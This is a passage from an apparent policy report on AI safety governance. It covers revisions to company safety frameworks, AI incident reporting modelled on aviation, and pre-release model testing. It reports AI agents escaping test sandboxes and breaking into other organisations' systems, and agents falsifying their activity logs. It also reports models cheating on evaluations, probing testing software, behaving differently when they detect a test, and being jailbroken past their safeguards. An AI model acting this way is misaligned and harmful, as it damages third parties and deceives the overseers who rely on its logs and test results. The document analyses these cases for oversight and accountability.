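| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
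| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. If the 173 new commitments are included, that share falls to just under half of all material changes. The lower figure doesn't show that the frameworks held steady overall, because Zhu gives every change the same weight, so a new promise to publish a report counts as much as the loss of a promise to stop training.

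In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, gave no company higher than a C+ in its safety index. Its evaluators said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### How far to trust the figures

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of Zhu's coding, including that of Anthropic's own policy. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. After the model did three more rounds, Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of those rounds differed from the existing codes. No second person coded the documents independently.

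The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, agreement on that question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because they drew the line between announced and partly announced differently. The lenient figure also fell from 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed rows to 30% at the end, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict figure and the direction of change therefore look fairly reliable, and the lenient figure less so.

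The selection of revisions probably makes companies look somewhat worse than they are. Anthropic published a copy with every change marked for five of its seven revisions, and Zhu left those five out of the averages because none of their changes could count as silent. Zhu traced one of the five separately and found only five material changes among 61 commitments. The study also doesn't compare AI companies with other industries, so 64% might be normal for documents of this kind.

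Companies seem to mention changes that weaken a commitment about as often as changes that strengthen one, but to be less clear about the direction when a commitment gets weaker. On Zhu's strict reading, they failed to identify 70% of the weakening changes and 52% of the strengthening ones. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether this is deliberate, and suggests that the people who write change logs may be keener on the measures they have added.

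### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 2.0, from October 2024, softened this to a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.0 still contained a narrower promise to pause training if a model in development needed better security than Anthropic had in place.

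Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that promise as well. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's main reason, which is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also complained that government had turned towards competitiveness and that safety had made little progress at the federal level, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

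This is the testing game described earlier, from the perspective of a developer that expects its rivals to skip testing. The argument is coherent, and Anthropic made it openly. It also offered published safety plans and regular risk reports in return. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, and in a close race every leading developer could honestly conclude that it has none.

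The new policy is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, under which Anthropic promised not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. That promise has no exception for a developer whose rivals are close behind. Since each company sets its own thresholds, Anthropic could probably argue that it still complies with the wording.

Anthropic said it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. It therefore never had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment at those levels, and a study of whether it followed the policy in force at any given time might find no violation. Its announcement also failed to identify 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0 on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one. One omitted change ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

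### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI took a different approach in the second version of its framework, published in April 2025. It kept its safeguards but reserved the right to adjust them if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The company listed the clause in its change log, and the press noticed it immediately. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* called it a sign of growing competitive pressure.

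OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. If OpenAI keeps to those conditions, outsiders will at least know when it lowers its safeguards. But such a clause lets the company relax its requirements without changing the text, so comparing versions, as Zhu did, would no longer detect the change.

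The same revision also dropped OpenAI's commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing, leaving only a clause that made third-party evaluation a matter of OpenAI's discretion. The 12 items in the change log did not include this change or a new footnote under which OpenAI would ordinarily require no extra safety measures for a model derived from one below the High threshold.

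### xAI's unexplained revisions

Zhu found no account of any kind for xAI's four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. In August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Until June 2026, its framework also had one of the few numerical limits in the industry. xAI would deploy a system only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The limit was lax, but anyone could check a result against it. xAI now promises instead to apply acceptance criteria with a margin of security to each risk, but gives no figure.

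The new wording resembles that of the European Union's code of practice, so xAI may have had an ordinary legal reason for the change, but it did not give one. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including xAI, may change their approach, but they promised to be open about it, "including their reasons, through public updates". Unless xAI published an explanation that Zhu missed, this is one of the clearest cases of an AI company breaking a promise, because the promise was specific and required publication.

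Some companies have also changed a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available to only those that exceed them.

### Is rewriting a promise the same as breaking it?

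Companies answer that they always meant to revise these documents. OpenAI describes its framework as "a living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had said from the start that it would need to improve its policy rapidly. Marchant makes the same point in favour of soft law in general, and the Seoul commitments expressly allow companies' approaches to change. A framework left unchanged since 2023 would be a bad guide to the models of 2026.

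Some revisions do make frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and its own findings about Astra, OpenAI decided to rewrite a framework that mostly dated from December 2023. Constantin reports that OpenAI had already made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing power. By the end of September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was working on a framework that would require structured evidence of safety before it continued any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

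The reply works well for changes that follow from learning more about the risks. It works less well for Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's clause on rivals, where the companies cited what competitors might do. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, which happens mostly because competitors carry on. If the company can withdraw the promise for that reason, rivals and governments have little reason to rely on it. A member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens, and a binding promise to pause would similarly hold a company to its plan when competitors give it a reason to back out.

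Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would have achieved little. If so, the case is evidence about the limits of soft law more than about Anthropic's good faith. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

Unannounced changes are an easier problem to fix. California and the EU's code of practice already require companies to explain revisions, and Zhu proposes also requiring them to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take companies very little work, and Anthropic already does something similar by publishing marked-up copies. A list would have revealed that OpenAI weakened its commitment on government access and that xAI dropped a number from its framework, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from publicly abandoning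 its promise to pause.

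## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

Learning from an incident takes four steps. Someone who knows about it reports it, an investigator works out why it happened, the investigator recommends changes, and someone with control over the system makes them. An overseer can do one step well and have no influence over the next. Aviation has practised all four for longer than most industries, so proposals for AI often borrow from it.

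### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In 1975 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards and errors, including their own. Pilots had good reason not to confess to an agency that could fine them and suspend their licences. NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports.

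Suppose a pilot climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude, nothing bad happens, and the pilot sends NASA a report. NASA date-stamps the strip of the report form that has the pilot's name on it and returns it as proof of filing. Analysts may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the pilot, and the report can go into a public database.

If the FAA learns of the error another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have filed a report within ten days, and the violation must have been inadvertent. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. A federal regulation also forbids the FAA to use the reports themselves in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes.

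Immunity is a promise not to use a legal power, so only the body that holds the power can offer it. In aviation incident reporting, NASA provides confidentiality, but the FAA provides immunity. A private group collecting reports of AI incidents could promise to keep names secret, but it could not stop a regulator from fining the company or a court from ordering the group to hand over its files. Where no regulator can fine developers, they mostly fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and only a legislature can protect them from lawsuits. Congress gave companies similar liability protection in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

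The system may also transfer less well to AI because it relies on individuals to report. A pilot has a personal licence to protect and can report without asking the airline. An engineer who sees an AI agent escape its test environment has no licence at stake, and the employer usually decides whether to tell anyone. Engineers therefore need protection from their employer more than from a regulator, and whistleblower laws are meant to provide it.

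### Databases built from news and public submissions

The best-known collections of AI incidents have no legal backing. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news coverage. Neither needs a developer's permission to list an incident, even an embarrassing one.

Public AI incident databases miss whatever the press and public don't notice. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of them. The Guardian was the most common source of the underlying reports, and Tesla and Facebook were the deployers listed most often. The database has grown since, but a crashed car or an offensive post is still much easier for a journalist to find than an agent that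 misbehaves inside a developer's own network.

The collections also count different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm to people, property, rights, infrastructure or the environment. If an AI agent got into a hospital's network and left without touching anything, the intrusion would probably count in the first collection but not the second. A rise in either total could reflect more accidents, more journalists covering AI or a few more volunteers.

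These databases help identify which kinds of harm reach the public. They are much less useful for finding causes, because news stories rarely explain what instructions an agent had or which safeguard failed. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection had only six data fields in common, and that neither recorded enough detail to analyse causes properly.

Companies see more technical detail, but they still miss some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which older high-risk industries track routinely.

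### What the law requires developers to report

Several laws now oblige, or will soon oblige, developers to report certain incidents to a government.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
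| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

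Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone it directly. But it concerns only high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the postponed rules for those systems begin. Article 55 matters more for frontier developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines under that article of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

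A short deadline achieves little if the definition leaves out most of what goes wrong. SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues break down into four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
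- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

In California's Act, only the clause on deception covers events that have not yet harmed anyone, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. New York's law originally set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but its final version adopts California's definition. The EU's AI Act is broader in that it counts serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights, but it also requires the harm to have happened.

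California's definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

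KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the Act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the Act's text is less clear. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. METR later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. A stricter official might therefore have argued that the clause on deception applied, although the state would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

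There is no public record yet of how many reports California has received. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests (text reproduced by CounselStack). The state may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed (CalMatters, 2025). The emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

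Some secrecy is reasonable because a report may describe a weakness that other attackers could use. But secrecy also makes the reporting duty harder to enforce. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but first has to learn that a company failed to report something. The deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that never searches its old test logs may never trigger it.

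Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a wider definition of an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a structured argument for why the model does not endanger national security. The developer would then have to report within 24 hours any event that weakened a claim in that argument. If it had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find software flaws, it would have to report a single convincing counterexample, even if nobody had used the flaw. This would catch near misses without the government having to list them all in advance. But unless someone reviewed the argument, a developer could reduce its reporting by claiming less. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the many problems of 2026 that happened in testing.

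Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, made the assessment from public information up to the end of August.

### Investigators with and without legal powers

A report usually contains one party's account, and the people who could confirm or correct it may expect to look bad. The NTSB can subpoena them if necessary.

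The NTSB still depends on cooperation. It normally invites the airline, the manufacturer and others to contribute technical staff, because they know the aircraft best. Federal law makes cooperation easier by barring anyone from using the Board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Congress made the Board fully independent of the transport department in 1974, reasoning that an agency responsible for transport could not properly investigate failures that might be partly its own.

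That independence mattered after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It blamed Boeing for inadequately training, guiding and overseeing its factory workers, and the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts. An investigator working for Boeing or the FAA might have established that the bolts were missing, but would have had much less reason to publish the failures by Boeing and the FAA.

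The US Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, but it still concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read US officials' email on Microsoft's servers. It also found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had published a post with a theory of how the hackers obtained a signing key, and later realised that it had no evidence for part of that theory. It corrected the post only after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

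So an investigator without legal powers can get useful evidence and embarrass a powerful company. But Microsoft sells a lot to the US government and had strong reasons to cooperate with a government board. The board was also weak in choosing its subjects. President Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never reviewed SolarWinds.

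The Cyber Safety Review Board was not established by statute, and its work ended when the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. At the time, it was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into US telephone companies. Subpoena power alone would not have prevented the dismissals, but a statute that set fixed terms for members would at least have made them harder.

England's health service offers a before-and-after comparison. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch started work in 2017 without its own statute. It examined failures that recurred across hospitals, such as patients receiving the wrong drug, and relied on hospitals to let its investigators in. Investigators could ask nurses and doctors to speak frankly but could not guarantee that a court would never see the interview notes.

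The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), a statutory organisation, replaced it in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. HSSIB can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions, and obstructing it is a crime. The Act also restricts who can see what witnesses tell HSSIB, although the High Court can order disclosure in some cases. Organisations that receive a recommendation must reply in writing by a deadline, but they do not have to follow the recommendation. Like the NTSB, HSSIB can obtain information and is entitled to a response, but it cannot control how hospitals treat patients.

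The protection for witnesses may matter as much as the power to compel them, because a nurse can answer a compulsory question truthfully and still leave out an important detail that nobody asked about. The comparison cannot show how much either change improved patient safety, because HSSIB publishes few investigations and many other things affect hospitals. A statute also doesn't make an investigator permanent. In July 2025 the UK government accepted a recommendation to move HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. But Parliament must change the law first, whereas the US government could remove all the cyber board's members by letter.

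### How often recipients follow the NTSB

By the end of 2025 the NTSB had issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed over 13,000 of them. Recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82% of the closed cases. That is an impressive record for advice, but it excludes recommendations that are still open. If none of those were ever carried out, the share would fall to roughly two-thirds, assuming the Board counts both totals in the same way.

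The Board also chooses what to recommend and decides for itself whether a response is acceptable. A request to circulate a safety notice counts as much toward the compliance rate as a request to redesign an aircraft's tail. As with treaties, a high rate may partly reflect modest demands.

Government agencies have a weaker record than the overall rate suggests. In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, but for the FAA alone it closed nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable. At the end of that year, 197 recommendations to the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses the Board considered unacceptable. The road safety agency had 62 of these, the FAA 60 and the railway regulator 38. The duty to reply makes refusals visible, but a department can evidently tolerate many of them.

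Changes that do happen can take many years. NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* gives several examples:

| Recommendation | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design airliners to withstand rapid reversals of the rudder, after a 2001 crash that killed 265 people | 2004 | FAA rule in November 2022 |
| Require charter operators to have a safety management system | 2016 | FAA rule in April 2024, with three years to comply |
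| Require cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two | 2018 | FAA rule in February 2026, for newly built aircraft only |

While the recommendation on charter operators was open, the Board repeated it in its reports on seven accidents that together killed 39 people. No one can know how many of them an earlier rule would have saved.

Private organisations sometimes move faster, though they have no duty to reply. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace a small locking ring whenever they take the surrounding part apart. The national association of crop-dusting pilots did more than the Board had asked by building free online training for its members. Both changes were cheap and mostly protected the aircraft's own users. The slow cases would have cost an industry far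 more. For example, extending the 25-hour recorder requirement to existing aircraft could affect about 13,500 of them.

The recorder case also shows a limit of the power to demand information. In July 2017 an Airbus at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and came down to about 100 feet before climbing away. The aircraft stayed in service, and its recorder taped over the cockpit conversation. The Board could have subpoenaed the recording, but it no longer existed. AI investigators face a similar problem if a developer deletes its logs or never records which tools an agent used. Unlike a cockpit recording, the logs may also be open to tampering by the agent under investigation. A legal duty to keep tamper-resistant logs could be as important to an AI investigator as a right to demand them.

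### The Washington midair collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. A published helicopter route passed beneath the approach to one of the runways, and in places a helicopter at its maximum permitted height could come within about 75 feet of a landing airliner.

The FAA had warnings from several sources. Over many years, pilots had described close calls with helicopters near the airport in voluntary reports, including some to ASRS. The NTSB reviewed the available records and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Local air traffic controllers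 had also suggested changes to the helicopter routes and charts, but the FAA had not made them.

Immunity had succeeded in getting people to report. But the FAA then either did not combine its data from several sources in a way that showed the danger of this particular route, or did not treat it as urgent. It also had all the legal authority it needed to move the route. In its final report, a year after the crash, the NTSB centred the probable cause on the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the data and act on earlier recommendations.

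The NTSB, which has no power to give orders, issued two urgent recommendations on 7 March 2025, while it was still investigating, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. But the deaths of 67 people had made refusal very hard. If the NTSB had made the same recommendations a year earlier, based on near misses alone, they might have joined the 60 to which the FAA's response remains unacceptable.

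The case shows why the number of reports should not be the main measure of success for AI incident reporting. An agency might receive thousands of reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions but have nobody assigned to find the important pattern in them, a problem that stronger powers would not fix.

### What outsiders could check in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' systems during security tests, although no law required the developers to tell the public.

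| Developer | Disclosed | Who noticed | Who investigated | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research, within agreed limits; California's attorney general | Hugging Face's own account; some of OpenAI's records from 18 days |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic, while reviewing past tests; two of three victims had not noticed | Anthropic, with its testing contractor | Little, because it did not name the victims |
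| Meta | 5 August | Meta did not specify | Meta; its testing contractor gave a brief account | Very little, because Meta named neither the model, the victim nor the date |

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before OpenAI had disclosed any connection, so OpenAI would have struggled to stay silent for long. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations when it announced its findings, as Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports. Meta made its disclosure six days after Anthropic.

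This sequence partly supports the case for voluntary disclosure. One company's announcement seems to have led the next to look harder or speak sooner, and Anthropic revealed intrusions that two of the victims might never have discovered. But much depended on luck. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, the public might have waited much longer to learn about any of these incidents.

The disclosures also revealed a shared cause. Both Anthropic and Meta used Irregular, an outside company that runs cybersecurity tests, and configuration errors had given both developers' models access to the internet. Irregular told Reuters that the Meta case was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Irregular planned to publish a paper on running such tests safely. The link became public only because both developers chose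 to disclose their incidents. A body that received reports from every developer could routinely check for a common contractor.

OpenAI allowed the most outside scrutiny. It gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, access to some of its records. Their report in late August went well beyond OpenAI's own account of how the agents had behaved. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them.

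Those are the questions the NTSB asked about Boeing. Because of the limits, readers could learn much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped the test earlier. This does not make the researchers' findings wrong, and if the researchers had not accepted those limits, there might have been no outside report. The Microsoft review suggests that investigators can get cooperation on broader terms without a subpoena. The cyber board defined its own questions, whereas OpenAI helped define METR's and Redwood's.

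Other officials had less success. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little result, Mission Local reports. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. California's attorney general opened an investigation and later sued, which may force OpenAI to hand over evidence. But because a lawsuit aims to establish liability, it gives a company reason to admit as little as possible, which is why Congress kept the NTSB's reports out of damages cases.

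The three disclosures were probably a small part of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, and the number cannot be compared with the three disclosures without knowing what counts as an incident. But no outside investigator could examine that many cases one by one, so someone has to decide which deserve attention, and for now the companies mostly do.

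### The US plan for reporting protocols

President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October 2026. The task force agreed to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The account mentioned no new laws or rules.

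MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is now considering mandatory incident reporting. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, described incident reporting as a central priority. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. It needed no reporting law to do this, but it had to know about the problem first.

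The task force does not want to rely entirely on what companies report. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

Until the task force reports, the most detailed federal request is in NIST's voluntary practices of October. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they ask developers to share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the National Security Agency. They also ask developers to tell the public what they can, as early as feasible. The practices cover much more than SB 53 because they include cases where an agent gets out of a test environment and harms nobody.

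The task force's plans may also create the problem that the FAA had in 1975. At the meeting where it agreed to collect notifications, it also decided to set up a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that includes the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. If that committee can read the notifications, developers have a reason to describe each incident as narrowly as their lawyers allow. The government could offer limited immunity for prompt and honest reports, as the FAA does, but federal agencies can waive only their own penalties. Protecting a developer from a state attorney general or a victim's lawsuit would take an Act of Congress, and would mean asking victims to give up a claim so that other companies could learn from the mistake.

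## Testing models with the developer's consent

Incident reviews begin after something has gone wrong, whereas evaluators try to find the problem earlier, ideally before a model's release. They measure what a model can do, such as how many hacking tasks it completes. They also test the training and filters that should stop it from helping a criminal with those tasks. Someone then has to act on the results by delaying the release, strengthening a safeguard or deciding that the model is safe enough.

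| Task | What it needs | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a released model | A public interface or downloadable weights | Almost anyone can get access, though a developer can close an account |
| Measure an unreleased model | The model, preferably with its safeguards off | The developer |
| Check safeguards against misuse by users | The product as users will meet it | The developer before release, almost anyone afterwards |
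| Check safeguards inside the company | Internal records, such as logs of what staff use the model for and what monitors caught | The developer |
| Act on the result | Authority over the release | The developer, or a government body with conduct power |

Suppose a tester asks a released model to break into a practice server, and it refuses. The tester learns that the safeguards block that request, but not whether the model is capable of the break-in. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, might discover that it is. Evaluators who want to measure capability therefore ask for a version without safeguards. For a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, only the developer can supply that version.

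Answering some questions about a model requires the developer's records as well as the model itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehaviour through successive steps of training and observing how the company's models behave in real use. An outsider with a copy of the finished model has neither kind of evidence. This matters more as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Another test could just as easily make a model look better than it is, and an outsider without data from real use would struggle to tell in which direction a test was wrong.

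### Released models

Anyone can test a public model without the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Customers can use such figures to choose between models, which gives a developer with a poor score a reason to improve.

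A bad test result is still useful after a closed model is released, because the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. And since early 2026, some of the worst incidents have happened during developers' own tests, before outsiders could buy the product.

### What early access can and cannot settle

Early access does not guarantee a usable measurement. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested it on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, to estimate the length of task the model completes half the time. But the model broke rules and exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures,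 and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those runs out removed so much data that the estimate was useless. METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

To its credit, OpenAI described the problem in its own account of the model. But if a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model above 100 hours, METR's estimates would have fallen on both sides of that threshold. The rule would also have to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it.

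AISI, the British institute, has had the same problem. In July 2026 it reported that models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. According to CyberScoop, they searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems and probed the testing software for ways to get the answer. When users challenged them, the models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. AISI found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods are responsible.

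Evaluators with deeper access can also cause incidents. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, which is normal for this kind of test, and deliberately gave it internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI published its own report of the incident on 4 August. A public body that asks companies for their most dangerous models needs to contain them at least as well as the companies do.

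### The British and American institutes

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release. The promise was slow to take effect. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and how it would feed back the results. That April, Politico reported that among the largest developers only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything like early access, and that the access was limited.

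Access improved later that year. AISI and the US institute that became CAISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then OpenAI's o1, before their releases. They published the results in November and December 2024. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best reference model. In the Claude tests, publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

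Anthropic had released the upgraded Claude in October, a month before the institutes published that finding. The institutes also warned readers not to treat their report as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They had measured its capabilities and checked its safeguards, but Anthropic decided whether to release it.

US testing depends on agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024, giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the original agreements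 did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover every frontier developer.

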